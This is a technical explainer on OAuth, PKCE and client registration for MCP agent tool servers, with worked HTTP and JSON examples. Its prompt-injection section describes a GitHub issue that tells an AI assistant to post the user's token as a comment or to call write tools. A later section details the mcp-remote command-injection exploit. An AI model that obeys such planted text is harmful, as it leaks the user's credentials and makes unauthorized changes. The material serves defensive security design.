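# OAuth and credential handling in AI agent tool connectors

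## Who holds which credential when an agent calls a tool

In an AI agent, a language model decides what to do next and ordinary software carries it out. Much of the work, such as reading a mailbox or querying a sales database, happens on servers that belong to someone else, and each server requires proof that the caller has permission. For remote tools, the standard way to get that proof is OAuth, a protocol that lets a person give one program limited access to their account with another.

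The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the open standard for connecting agent software to tool servers, and its authorization rules build on OAuth. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released it in November 2024. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits, up fourfold within the year, and over 950 servers in Claude's connector directory.

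### One request, from the user to the issue list

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to summarise the open issues (bug reports and feature requests) in a GitHub repository. GitHub runs an MCP server, and its documentation lists a tool named `list_issues` (GitHub, 2026). The tool takes the repository's owner and name, plus optional filters such as labels and dates, but has no parameter for a password or key.

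The model reads the user's request alongside descriptions of the available tools and writes a proposed call to `list_issues` as text. The harness, the program that runs the model in a loop, reads that text and makes the call through its MCP client. The client attaches an access token (a short-lived credential that accompanies each request) and sends the request to GitHub's MCP server. The server checks the token and fetches the issues from GitHub's ordinary programming interface. The issues return by the same route, and the harness adds them to the model's input.

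The authorization server and the sandbox are not involved in this call. When the user first connected GitHub to the agent, the authorization server asked for the user's consent and issued the token. The sandbox, an isolated environment for model-written code, is used only if the model writes a script, for instance to count issues by label over several years. Such a script may need its own credential, placed in an environment the model can inspect.

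| Party | In the example | Credential |
|---|---|---|
| User | Owns the GitHub account | GitHub login, which the user enters only on GitHub's own page |
| Model | Proposes `list_issues` | None, if the harness keeps tokens out of its text |
| Harness, with the MCP client | Makes the call | Access token, often a refresh token too |
| Sandbox | Idle unless the model writes code | Whatever someone puts there |
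| MCP server | GitHub's tool endpoint | Receives the access token with each request; may need another for the service behind it |
| Authorization server | GitHub's login and consent pages | Issues tokens and can revoke them |
| Service behind the server | GitHub's interface to issues and code | Checks what the MCP server presents |

The last connection, from the MCP server to the service, is the least settled. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, pointed out that MCP had not fully standardised how a server logs in to the platform behind it, and that many servers rely on custom arrangements. In this example, GitHub runs both the MCP server and the service. If an outside company offered the same tool, its server would need its own way to access each user's GitHub account.

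### What OAuth delegates

Before OAuth, an application that needed a user's data typically asked for the user's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems with this. The application has to store the password, usually in clear text. It gets access to the whole account, with no limit on how long the access lasts or which data it covers. To revoke one application's access, the user has to change the password, which cuts off all the others too. A break-in at any one application exposes everything the password protects.

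OAuth replaces the shared password with a separate credential for each application. In Hardt's example, a user wants a printing service to fetch photos from a photo-sharing site. The user logs in at a server the photo site trusts and approves the request there, and the printing service receives a token for the photos instead of the password. The specification defines four roles: the resource owner (the user), the client (the printing service), the resource server (the photo site) and the authorization server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* page uses the same roles, with the MCP client as the OAuth client and the MCP server as the resource server.

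MCP builds on OAuth 2.1, which is still a draft. It combines a decade of security amendments and drops features that proved insecure. The definitions that follow come from *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), whose sixteenth version appeared in September. The current MCP revision cites the thirteenth version.

An access token is a string that represents what the user has granted. The client treats it as opaque and presents it to the resource server. The authorization server sets a short expiry to limit the damage from a leaked token. It may also issue a longer-lived refresh token, which the client exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire. The client sends the refresh token only to the authorization server.

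Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, including a thief. Hardt and colleagues recommend tying tokens to a cryptographic key that the sender must prove it has, but the basic MCP request carries a plain bearer token in an HTTP header.

Scope is the list of permissions attached to a token. OAuth lets each authorization server define these permissions, and they can be coarse. On GitHub's server, `list_issues` requires the `repo` scope, as do `issue_write`, which creates and edits issues, `create_pull_request`, and `actions_run_trigger`, which can start automated workflows. A token that meets the scope requirement for listing issues therefore also meets it for these write operations.

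OAuth also classifies clients by whether they can keep a secret. A confidential client, such as a web application on a company's server, uses its secret to identify itself to the authorization server. A public client, such as a desktop program, cannot keep one, because anyone who installs the program can extract a secret shipped in every copy. A coding agent on a laptop is a public client, while one that runs on its vendor's servers can be confidential. For public clients, PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), a one-time secret that ties the token request to the client that began the login, partly replaces the missing client secret. Each installation does receive its own tokens, and Hardt thought even an installed program could protect those acceptably.

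OAuth has a smaller advantage over long-lived API keys than over passwords. GitHub's version of such a key is the personal access token, which a user creates on the website and pastes into the agent's settings. The token can have limited scopes, and the user can revoke it without changing the password, so several of Hardt's complaints do not apply. However, it stays in a file or a variable for as long as it is valid, and the user has to maintain it. In its documentation, GitHub advises users to rotate these tokens regularly, keep a separate one for each project and restrict who can read the files that contain them. GitHub also notes there that some agent programs accept the token only if the user writes it directly into a configuration file. When GitHub (2025) opened its remote server to general use, it called OAuth the more secure choice because the credentials are short-lived and renew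 automatically.

OAuth can also widen access gradually. By January, GitHub's server handled three kinds of credential differently (GitHub, 2026). With a classic personal access token, it read the token's scopes at startup and hid the tools they did not cover. With a newer fine-grained token, it showed every tool and relied on GitHub's API to reject calls the token did not permit. With OAuth, the remote server requested additional scopes when a tool needed them.

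### Local servers and remote servers

The servers described so far are reached at a web address. MCP also supports servers that run on the user's own machine, and these get their credentials from a different source.

A local server normally uses the stdio transport, in which the harness starts the server as a separate process and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output. Neither logs in to the other, because the harness launched the server. The server still has to authenticate to GitHub, and under the MCP specification it takes the credential for this from its environment. GitHub's local server has read it from an environment variable, `GITHUB_PERSONAL_ACCESS_TOKEN`, which the harness sets when it starts the process. The MCP server then holds the long-lived token, and the MCP client has no OAuth token to attach.

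The variable is no longer the only way to authenticate. In July GitHub (2026) described a login built into the local server. It uses an MCP feature called URL elicitation, in which the server sends the client a web address that the user opens to sign in. This is the server's own login to GitHub, and it involves no OAuth exchange between the MCP client and the MCP server.

The OAuth rules apply to remote servers, which use HTTP. In the simplest case, the user's configuration contains only the server's address, and the program opens a login window. This is the default in GitHub's setup guide, according to which the server can reach only the scopes the user approves at sign-in. But HTTP connections don't always use OAuth. The same guide shows how to put a personal access token in the request header instead, which the remote server accepts.

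### What MCP requires, and since when

Authorization is optional in MCP, so a server that offers public weather data, for example, can answer anyone. Under the specification, implementations that support authorization "should" follow the OAuth rules if they use HTTP and should not if they use stdio. In standards language, "should" allows justified exceptions, so the specification doesn't show how many servers actually use OAuth.

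When an MCP server and client follow the authorization rules, the server must publish a document that points to its authorization server. The client must name the target server whenever it asks for a token, and it must send the token in a header with every HTTP request, never in the web address. The MCP server must check that it is the token's audience, meaning the server for which the authorization server issued the token, and reject any other token. It must not pass the client's token to another service. If a token is invalid or expired, the server returns the HTTP error 401, which signals that the client needs a new one.

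These rules accumulated over five revisions. In November 2024 the Model Context Protocol (2024) had no authentication rules and let clients and servers negotiate their own. The March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced OAuth 2.1, required PKCE for every client and recommended Dynamic Client Registration (DCR), in which a client obtains its identifier by calling an open registration endpoint. In its worked example, the MCP server was also the authorization server. In June the Model Context Protocol (2025) separated the two roles and required clients to name the server a token is for, so that a malicious server could not collect tokens meant for others. The November revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) recommended Client ID Metadata Documents (CIMD), in which a client's identifier is an HTTPS address where it publishes its own description, and added step-by-step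 consent to further scopes. Two months later, Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed* (2026) still described the June version as the more widely implemented. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* for July 2026, the revision now in force, deprecated DCR in favour of CIMD and added an issuer check, in which clients confirm that a login response came from the authorization server they had recorded beforehand. Since then, the only authorization change in the Model Context Protocol working draft has been to the version of the CIMD standard that implementations must follow.

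### Prompt injection

These rules all govern traffic between programs, but they don't govern what the model reads, which in the running example includes text written by strangers.

Instructions from the harness, the user's request and the results of earlier tool calls all reach the model as one sequence of text. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by planting text that the model will read and may follow as an instruction. For example, anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue on most public repositories. An attacker could write an issue that starts like a normal bug report, then asks any AI assistant to find the GitHub token in the local configuration and post it as a comment "for debugging". A model that reads the issue might comply, whereas a conventional program would only display the text. Training a model to ignore such requests makes compliance less likely but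 doesn't rule it out, and the attacker can keep trying by filing more issues.

South attributes part of the difficulty to how people instruct agents. A button click is a clear, auditable grant of intent, but an agent given a forwarded email thread or a scanned invoice has to work out what the user wants done and how much authority the user is granting. Nothing in the material marks which sentences carry that authority.

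A model can't reliably keep a token in its context secret. The token can appear in a reply, in the arguments of a tool call or in code for the sandbox. Telling the model never to reveal it may not help, because the model may follow an attacker's instructions instead. Since the token is a bearer token, anyone who reads it in the issue's comments can use it until it expires or someone revokes it. The ordinary MCP call avoids this problem because the client adds the token after the model has finished writing. Credential injection applies the same idea more widely, with a trusted component adding the real secret to a request after the model or sandbox has sent it.

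An attacker may not need to see the token. They can plant text that tells the model to call `issue_write` or start a workflow. The harness attaches a valid token, the MCP server confirms that it has the right audience and the `repo` scope, and the call succeeds. Hiding the token doesn't prevent this, so the remedy is to restrict what the agent can do. GitHub's server has a read-only mode that blocks this attack by leaving out the write tools, although the token still allows writes if it is used elsewhere.

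## Finding the authorization server and identifying the client

A user who connects an agent to a remote tool server often supplies only a web address. Before the MCP client can open a login page, it has to find out which authorization server issues tokens for that address. It also needs a client identifier that the authorization server will accept, even if the client's developers have never heard of the tool server.

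### From a refused request to a login address

Take an imaginary issue tracker whose MCP server is at `https://mcp.tracker.example/mcp`. The client starts with an ordinary MCP request, here for the list of tools, and attaches no token:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: mcp.tracker.example
Mcp-Method: tools/list
```

The server refuses with a 401. Its response can include `WWW-Authenticate`, a standard HTTP header that describes the credentials a server expects:

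```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  resource_metadata="https://mcp.tracker.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp",
  scope="issues:read"
```

`Bearer` is the type of token, `scope` lists the permissions this request needs, and `resource_metadata` is the address of a document about the server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) lets a server leave that address out of the header if it publishes the document at a well-known address, which clients can work out because a standard fixes its form. The client inserts `/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource` between the host and the path of the server's address, as in the address above. If it finds nothing there, it tries the same well-known path at the root of the host.

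Jones, Hunt and Parecki, in *OAuth 2.0 Protected Resource Metadata*, a standard also known as RFC 9728, defined the format of the document:

```json
{
  "resource": "https://mcp.tracker.example/mcp",
  "authorization_servers": ["https://login.tracker.example"],
  "scopes_supported": ["issues:read"]
}
```

Before using any of this, the client must check that `resource` is identical to the address it originally called. Without that check, an attacker could publish a document that pairs the tracker's identifier with a login server of their choice. If the 401 response listed no scopes, the client requests everything in `scopes_supported`, which under the Model Context Protocol should contain only the scopes needed for basic use.

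MCP requires at least one entry under `authorization_servers`. If there are several, the client chooses. Jones and colleagues did not specify how a client should judge whether a listed server is the right one. They warned that if the client chooses wrongly, an attacker could sit undetected between the client and a genuine authorization server.

Each entry is an issuer identifier, an HTTPS address that serves as the authorization server's name. The client uses it to work out the address of a second document, which can follow either of two conventions. *OAuth 2.0 Authorization Server Metadata* (RFC 8414; Jones, Sakimura and Bradley, 2018) places the document under `/.well-known/oauth-authorization-server`. OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, uses `/.well-known/openid-configuration`. An authorization server needs to publish the document at only one of these addresses, so an MCP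 client has to try both, starting with the OAuth address. If the issuer identifier has a path, there is a third address to try, because `/.well-known/openid-configuration` can come before or after that path.

```json
{
  "issuer": "https://login.tracker.example",
  "authorization_endpoint": "https://login.tracker.example/authorize",
  "token_endpoint": "https://login.tracker.example/token",
  "registration_endpoint": "https://login.tracker.example/register",
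  "code_challenge_methods_supported": ["S256"],
  "client_id_metadata_document_supported": true
}
```

The client sends the user's browser to the authorization endpoint and later requests tokens from the token endpoint. The registration endpoint is for DCR, and the last field indicates support for CIMD. If `code_challenge_methods_supported` is missing, the server does not support PKCE, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires the client not to proceed.

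The `issuer` value in the metadata must match, character for character, the identifier the client used to build the metadata URL. If a client fetches metadata from `attacker.example` and the document lists `honest.example` as the issuer, the client must discard the document. If the values match, the client records the issuer because it will need it again when the login response arrives.

These comparisons show only that each document describes the host that served it. A malicious MCP server with its own login server can pass them all by describing itself accurately.

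### Registration between strangers

An authorization server needs the client's name to show on the consent page and a list of redirect addresses where it may send the browser after login. The redirect carries an authorization code, a short-lived value that the client exchanges for tokens, so whoever controls the redirect address receives the code. Traditionally, a developer supplies these details to each provider by hand and gets a client identifier in return.

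That works badly for MCP, as Carleton and Parecki (2025) explained in *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents*, which proposed adding CIMD to the protocol. A developer can't register a client with a server that doesn't exist when the client ships. Users could register the client themselves, but they would have to create and paste credentials for every server. The proposal was written for cases where a user discovers a server that the client's developer has never heard of, and the server's operator has never heard of the client. Carleton and Parecki also noted that MCP has far more servers than clients, much as the web has more services than browsers, and that operators often want to admit only clients they trust.

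Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) recommends an order of preference. A client uses a pre-registered identifier if it has one for that server, then CIMD if the authorization server advertises it, then DCR. If none of these is available, it asks the user to enter the details.

**Pre-registration** is the traditional method. The identifier, and sometimes a secret, is either built into the client or entered by the user in a form. The operator can vet each client, which suits companies with an existing relationship.

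**DCR** automates the form. The client posts its own description to the registration endpoint, and the authorization server creates a record and returns a new identifier:

```http
POST /register HTTP/1.1
Host: login.tracker.example
Content-Type: application/json

{
  "client_name": "Example Coding Agent",
  "redirect_uris": ["http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback"],
  "application_type": "native",
  "token_endpoint_auth_method": "none"
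}
```

Since July, MCP clients have had to include `application_type`. OpenID Connect's registration rules treat a missing value as `web`, and a server that applies the rules for web applications may reject a redirect to the user's own machine. Desktop programs, mobile apps, command-line tools and locally run web applications should therefore use `native`. A browser application on a remote host should use `web`. Authorization servers without OpenID Connect ignore the field. If a server still rejects the registration, the client should show a useful error and may retry with a different type or redirect address.

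Nobody vouches for the information in a dynamic client registration (DCR) request, so an attacker can use a well-known agent's name and, if the server accepts any callback address, supply one that the attacker controls.

**CIMD** reverses the direction. The client's developer publishes the description once, on the web, and the address of that file becomes the client identifier. MCP requires only three fields:

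```json
{
  "client_id": "https://agent.example/oauth/client.json",
  "client_name": "Example Coding Agent",
  "redirect_uris": ["http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback"]
}
```

When a login request arrives with this address as its `client_id`, the authorization server fetches the file. Parecki and Smith (2026), in *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document*, the current draft of the standard, set out most of the checks that follow:

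1. The identifier must be an HTTPS address with a path beyond `/`, and with no fragment (the part after a `#`) or embedded username.
2. The host must not resolve to a special-use IP address, such as one on a private network.
3. The file must come back with HTTP status 200. The authorization server does not follow redirects, and it should stop reading at a size limit, for which the draft recommends 5 kilobytes.
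4. The file must be valid JSON with the required fields, and its `client_id` must equal the address exactly. Adding `:443` to the host makes it a different client, even though the address leads to the same place.
5. The redirect address in the login request must appear in `redirect_uris`. The port may differ if the address points back to the user's own machine, because desktop programs often use whichever port is free.

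The July revision of MCP cites the first version of this draft, which lacked the status-200 rule and the ban on a bare `/` path.

The file is public, so it can't contain a client secret, but it can contain a public key. A client that holds the matching private key, such as an agent running on its vendor's servers, can sign its token requests and count as a confidential client. If the file specifies no authentication method, as in the example, the authorization server treats the client as public.

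With CIMD, an operator can decide whether to trust a client based on its domain. An open server might accept any HTTPS identifier, while a restricted one accepts a few known domains. Parecki and Smith also suggest intermediate policies, such as an extra warning for a client's first 100 users or for a recently registered domain. They recommend showing the identifier's hostname on the consent page because the name and logo are self-reported. Anyone with a domain can publish a file with the name "Example Coding Agent", but only someone who controls `agent.example` can publish it there.

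| | Who vouches for the client | What the authorization server stores | What an attacker can fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-registration | The operator, as far as it vets applicants | One record per registered client | A public client's identifier, which is not secret |
| DCR | Nobody | A record for every registration | Name, logo and, if the server accepts them, redirect addresses |
| CIMD | Whoever controls the domain | A cached copy of the file | Name and logo under another domain; the whole client if it redirects to the user's machine |

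CIMD makes the client's security depend on its domain. If the developer lets the domain expire, the next owner can publish a new file at the same address and take over the client's identity. Authorization servers can limit the harm by asking users for consent again when important fields change, but the draft leaves that decision to them. CIMD also works poorly for clients under development, since a program on a developer's laptop usually has no public address. Parecki and Smith suggest that authorization servers offer a hosting service for test clients and label those clients clearly on the consent page.

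### Why DCR is on its way out, slowly

DCR's main burden falls on whoever runs the authorization server. Carleton and Parecki objected that operators have to maintain a database that can grow without limit, decide when entries expire and rely on whatever each client claims about itself. The identifiers are also short-lived, so they work poorly for allowlists and audits. With CIMD, the operator keeps only a cache, which the proposal recommends refreshing at least every 24 hours, and an agent has the same identifier for all its users.

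There were also arguments against CIMD. It was still a draft that few besides the social network Bluesky had implemented, while DCR was a finished standard. CIMD also requires every client developer to host a file, even one who ships only a desktop program. Carleton and Parecki thought this was a small burden, since most clients already have a website. They were more worried that another registration method would make MCP authorization harder to implement, and argued that the proposal should be adopted only if CIMD was clearly the better default.

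They also considered repairing DCR with signed statements about the client, but hosting keys and signing the statements would have added work. They judged client certificates impractical in an open ecosystem because these would have needed a certificate authority that everyone trusted.

DCR has been deprecated since July 2026. New implementations should not adopt it, but it remains in the specification for authorization servers that don't support CIMD. According to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026), the maintainers can remove it no earlier than the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027.

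How long clients need DCR in practice depends largely on the makers of login software. According to setup notes from Agentic Community, a project that documents an MCP gateway, Claude's coding agent can register itself through DCR with Keycloak, Auth0 and Okta, but someone has to register it beforehand with Amazon's Cognito, or with Microsoft's Entra if it is a public client. If a client dropped DCR today, someone would have to register it manually with any login product that supports DCR but not yet CIMD.

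### Client credentials belong to one issuer

With DCR or pre-registration, the client must store an identifier and perhaps a secret. The MCP server's address is an unreliable key for these, because the server can change its authorization server at any time by sending a new 401 response that points to updated metadata. RFC 9728 allows this so that operators can switch authorization servers without coordinating with every client.

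If the issue tracker moves its login from `login.tracker.example` to another provider, a client that looks up its credentials by the tracker's address would send the old identifier and secret to the new provider. At best, the login fails. If an attacker has taken over the MCP server and changed the metadata, the client sends its secret to the attacker.

For this reason, the July revision requires clients to store such credentials under the `issuer` value of the authorization server that issued them and never use them with another. When the issuer changes, a client that relies on DCR registers again. A client with pre-registered details can't register itself, so it should show an error. The same separation applies to tokens when an MCP server lists several authorization servers.

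A client that uses a Client ID Metadata Document (CIMD) can present the same identifier to a new authorization server without registering again, because the identifier is the developer's web address and identifies the same client on every server.

### Impersonation on the user's own machine

A desktop agent typically receives the login result by running a small web server on the user's computer, at an address such as `http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback` or its `localhost` equivalent. Any other program on that computer can listen at that address if the port is free.

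A malicious program can exploit this by starting a login with the genuine agent's CIMD address as its own `client_id`. The authorization server fetches the genuine file, finds the redirect address in it and shows the user the genuine agent's name. If the user approves, the browser delivers the authorization code to the malicious program, which is listening on the expected port. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because it only checks that the program requesting the token is the one that began the login, and the malicious program did both.

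Carleton and Parecki acknowledged that CIMD can't prevent this by itself and DCR has the same weakness. MCP requires authorization servers to display the redirect hostname and recommends an additional warning when a client redirects only to `localhost`. The impostor and the real agent use the same address, so neither measure distinguishes them. The warning may still stop a user who wasn't trying to log in.

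A stronger defence is to have the developer's server sign each login after checking that the request comes from the genuine program. Apple's DeviceCheck and Google's Play Integrity can supply evidence of this on phones, but not every platform has an equivalent. The developer could instead rely on the user's existing login to the agent. Signing makes the attack harder, although an impostor might still relay its requests through the signing server.

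### Fetching an address that an attacker chose

CIMD also lets strangers make an authorization server send requests. An attacker can submit a `client_id` that points to an administration page inside the operator's network that the server can reach but the attacker can't. This is called server-side request forgery.

Parecki and Smith therefore forbid production servers from fetching any address that resolves to a special-use IP range, including addresses inside the file, such as the logo's. The server has to check the IP address as well as the hostname, because an attacker can make a harmless-looking name resolve to an internal machine. The ban on redirects prevents an attacker from using one to reach the same machine. Carleton and Parecki also advise limiting how often the server makes these requests and fetching the file only after the user has logged in, so that anonymous visitors can't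 trigger them.

They were less concerned that attackers would use many authorization servers together to flood a website. The attacker uses about as much bandwidth to trigger each fetch as the fetch directs at the target, and caching reduces the number of fetches.

MCP clients face the same problem during discovery, when they fetch metadata from whatever authorization server an unknown MCP server specifies. An agent running on its vendor's servers could probe the vendor's internal network. Jones and colleagues recommend precautions such as blocking internal addresses but don't require them. A blanket block would stop an employee's agent from using a login server on the company's own network.

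### Hostile metadata and the mcp-remote flaw

A malicious MCP server can also use its metadata for phishing, by directing the user to a fake login page that collects their password. RFC 9728 suggests two measures that reduce this risk but don't eliminate it: showing the authorization server's domain before login, and supporting password managers, which normally fill in a password only on the site it belongs to.

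In 2025 researchers found a way to attack a user's computer before any login page appeared. The flaw, CVE-2025-6514, was in mcp-remote, a popular program that let agent software built only for local MCP servers connect to remote ones. *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote*, published by the software security company JFrog on 9 July 2025, showed that a malicious server could run commands on the user's machine as soon as mcp-remote connected. JFrog's accompanying advisory, *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), rates the flaw's severity 9.6 out of 10 and credits Or Peles with the discovery.

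The attack followed the discovery steps above. JFrog's test server answered the first request with a 401 and refused the request for protected resource metadata too. The client then fell back to looking for authorization server metadata on the MCP server itself. There it found a document that looked normal except for one field:

```json
"authorization_endpoint": "file:/c:/windows/system32/calc.exe"
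```

The client registered with the test server through DCR and added the usual login parameters to the endpoint. Then mcp-remote passed the resulting address to a package that opens web addresses in the browser. On Windows, this package built a command for PowerShell, a command shell, and PowerShell started the calculator instead of a browser.

At this stage the attacker could start a program but not give it instructions. JFrog's researchers then used PowerShell's syntax for running a command inside a piece of text. The client's URL handling replaced the spaces such a command needs in a normal web address, but kept them in an address with an invented scheme (the part before the colon), so the researchers could run any command. On macOS and Linux, where the package used no shell, they could start programs but had little control over the arguments.

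Attackers could also use a legitimate server, either by hijacking it or, if the user connected over unencrypted HTTP, by altering its traffic from within the local network.

The issuer check would not have stopped the attack, because the hostile document could name its own host correctly. Current MCP rules require HTTPS for every authorization server endpoint, and a client that enforced this would have rejected the `file:` address. On Windows, though, an `https://` address could probably have worked too. JFrog described starting a program through a command embedded in the hostname of an `http://` address, and PowerShell handles such a command the same way however the address begins. A client must therefore also avoid passing the address to any shell that might interpret it.

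The flaw affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 of mcp-remote, and its maintainer, Glen Maddern, fixed it in version 0.1.16.

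## The authorization code flow with PKCE, step by step

Once an MCP client has found the authorization server and has an identifier there, it can start the login, which uses OAuth's authorization code flow. The user logs in and consents in a browser, and the authorization server sends an authorization code back through that browser. The client then exchanges the code for tokens in a direct request to the token endpoint. This keeps the tokens out of web addresses, which can end up in browser histories and logs. The code still travels in a web address, so another program may be able to read it.

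### The interception problem

*Proof Key for Code Exchange by OAuth Public Clients* (RFC 7636; Sakimura, Bradley and Agarwal, 2015) introduced PKCE to stop an attack that had already occurred.

The attack involves two apps on one phone. The genuine app registers its own URL scheme, such as `com.example.app:`, with the operating system and uses an address with that scheme for its login redirect, so the redirect opens the app. Some operating systems let several apps register the same scheme. If a malicious app registers it too, the phone may send the code to that app, which can exchange it for an access token. HTTPS doesn't help, because the code leaks inside the phone, after the encrypted connection has ended.

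The authorization server can't distinguish the two apps, because every copy of the genuine app has the same client identifier and a public client can't keep a secret. Earlier OAuth advice relied on each installation having its own secret or redirect address, but these apps had neither.

A desktop agent normally receives the code on a local network port instead. *OAuth 2.0 for Native Apps* (Denniss and Bradley, 2017) warns that other programs may be able to intercept it there too on some operating systems.

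### The verifier and the challenge

With PKCE, the client generates a new random secret for every login, called the code verifier. It puts a hash of the verifier, called the code challenge, in the login request:

```text
challenge = BASE64URL(SHA-256(ASCII(verifier)))
```

SHA-256 turns any input into 32 bytes and is designed to make recovering the input from those bytes impractical. Base64url encodes bytes as letters, digits, hyphens and underscores, which are safe in a web address.

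The authorization server stores the challenge with the code it issues. To redeem the code, the client must send the verifier. The server hashes it, compares the result with the stored challenge and refuses to issue tokens if they differ. A program that has stolen only the code can't supply the verifier, which the client sends over an encrypted connection straight to the token endpoint.

RFC 7636 includes a worked example that developers can use to test their code. It starts with 32 random bytes, of which the first three are 116, 24 and 223. Base64url joins the bits of each three bytes and splits them into four groups of six:

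```text
bytes        116       24        223
binary       01110100  00011000  11011111
regrouped    011101  000001  100011  011111
values       29      1       35      31
characters   d       B       j       f
```

Encoding all 32 bytes this way produces a verifier of 43 characters, the shortest length the standard allows (the longest is 128). The client then hashes those 43 characters, not the original bytes. The hash begins with the bytes 19, 211 and 30, which base64url turns into `E9Me`:

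```text
verifier     dBjftJeZ4CVP-mB92K27uhbUJU1p1r_wW1gFWFOEjXk
challenge    E9Melhoa2OwvFrEMTJguCHaoeK1t8URWbuGJSstw-cM
```

In Python, the whole computation takes a few lines:

```python
import base64, hashlib, secrets

def b64url(data):
    return base64.urlsafe_b64encode(data).rstrip(b"=").decode()

verifier = b64url(secrets.token_bytes(32))
challenge = b64url(hashlib.sha256(verifier.encode("ascii")).digest())
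```

An attacker who sees the challenge could try to find the verifier by hashing guesses until one matches. Thirty-two random bytes have 2^256 possible values, or about 10^77, so a machine that tried a trillion trillion guesses per second would need more than 10^45 years on average. PKCE therefore doesn't add a salt, the extra value that websites mix into passwords before hashing them, because salts slow down attacks on short, guessable inputs. The estimate holds only if the verifier comes from a cryptographic random number generator, since one derived from the time of day would be easy to guess.

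The standard also defines a method called `plain`, in which the challenge is the verifier itself. This still stops an attacker who sees only the server's response. But an attacker who also sees the login request can read the verifier there and use it to redeem the code. Sakimura and colleagues added the hashed method, `S256`, because operating systems had leaked such requests through their HTTP logs. They kept `plain` only for older deployments and for devices that can't compute the hash.

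The default method is `plain` when a request doesn't specify one. If a client hashes its verifier but omits `code_challenge_method=S256`, a server that accepts `plain` will compare the verifier directly with the hash and reject the login. The client must not retry with `plain` after an `S256` request fails. Servers that support PKCE have to support `S256`, and servers that don't support PKCE ignore the parameter, so an error means the server is faulty or someone is tampering with the traffic.

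### A desktop agent's login

Suppose a desktop agent is connecting to the imaginary issue tracker, whose authorization server is `login.tracker.example`. The agent's Client ID Metadata Document is at `https://agent.example/oauth/client.json`.

The agent generates a verifier and a second random value, `state`. It also starts a small web server on the loopback interface, a network address that only programs on the same computer can reach. In a single record for this login, it saves the verifier, the `state` value and the issuer from the authorization server's validated metadata. Then it opens the user's browser at this address, shown here on several lines:

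```text
https://login.tracker.example/authorize
  ?response_type=code
  &client_id=https%3A%2F%2Fagent.example%2Foauth%2Fclient.json
  &redirect_uri=http%3A%2F%2F127.0.0.1%3A51004%2Fcallback
  &scope=issues%3Aread
  &state=kV3mT8wZq1
  &code_challenge=E9Melhoa2OwvFrEMTJguCHaoeK1t8URWbuGJSstw-cM
  &code_challenge_method=S256
  &resource=https%3A%2F%2Fmcp.tracker.example%2Fmcp
```

(`resource` names the MCP server that should accept the token.)

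"OAuth 2.0 for Native Apps" (Denniss and Bradley) requires installed programs to use a separate browser for this step. A program that embeds a browser window can copy the user's password and cookies, and the user has to log in again in each such program, even if they are already logged in through their ordinary browser.

The tracker's login server checks the request and asks for consent. It should ask even if the user has approved this agent before, unless it can verify the client's identity, because any program can present a public client's identifier. When the user approves, the server redirects the browser to the agent's local address:

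```http
HTTP/1.1 302 Found
Location: http://127.0.0.1:51004/callback
  ?code=Qc7vN2xR9b
  &state=kV3mT8wZq1
  &iss=https%3A%2F%2Flogin.tracker.example
```

The agent compares `state` and `iss` (the issuer) with its saved record. If they match, it sends the code and the verifier to the token endpoint:

```http
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: login.tracker.example
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

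grant_type=authorization_code
&code=Qc7vN2xR9b
&client_id=https%3A%2F%2Fagent.example%2Foauth%2Fclient.json
&redirect_uri=http%3A%2F%2F127.0.0.1%3A51004%2Fcallback
&code_verifier=dBjftJeZ4CVP-mB92K27uhbUJU1p1r_wW1gFWFOEjXk
&resource=https%3A%2F%2Fmcp.tracker.example%2Fmcp
```

The authorization server checks the code and the verifier, then returns an access token and possibly a refresh token. From then on, the agent attaches the access token to its MCP requests.

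The local address uses plain HTTP, which is acceptable because the request never leaves the computer. Duende Software (2026), which makes login software, published registration code that allows a native client to use an `http` redirect only to its own machine and requires a web client to use `https`. Denniss and Bradley recommend writing the address as `127.0.0.1` instead of `localhost`, because a program that listens on `localhost` may accidentally accept connections from the network, and a misconfigured computer may resolve the name incorrectly. They also advise opening the port only when the login starts and closing it as soon as the response arrives.

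### What MCP adds to PKCE

Under RFC 7636, a client doesn't need to know whether a server supports PKCE. It can send the extra parameters to every server, because servers without PKCE ignore them. The login then succeeds without PKCE's protection, and the client gets no sign that it is missing.

MCP requires clients to use `S256` whenever they are technically capable of it. Clients must also refuse to proceed if the server's metadata lacks `code_challenge_methods_supported`, a field that OpenID Connect's metadata standard doesn't define. Many OpenID Connect providers include it anyway, but an MCP client has to reject any provider that omits it, even if that provider's PKCE support works. MCP therefore requires authorization servers that use OpenID Connect discovery to include the field.

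Developers can easily omit PKCE without noticing. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), developers wrote Google login code with or without an AI assistant, and every implementation used the authorization code flow without PKCE. An authorization server can catch this mistake by requiring a challenge from every client and returning an error when it is missing.

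### The redirect address and the state value

The authorization server must send the code only to an address that the client has registered. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (RFC 9700) requires the server to compare the requested and registered addresses as exact strings, except that the port of a loopback address may differ.

Some authorization servers used to accept redirect URI patterns such as `https://*.somesite.example/*`, meant to allow any subdomain. If a server let the first asterisk match any characters, the pattern would also match `https://attacker.example/.somesite.example`, and the attacker would receive the code. Even a server that matches the pattern correctly will send codes to a forgotten subdomain that an attacker has taken over.

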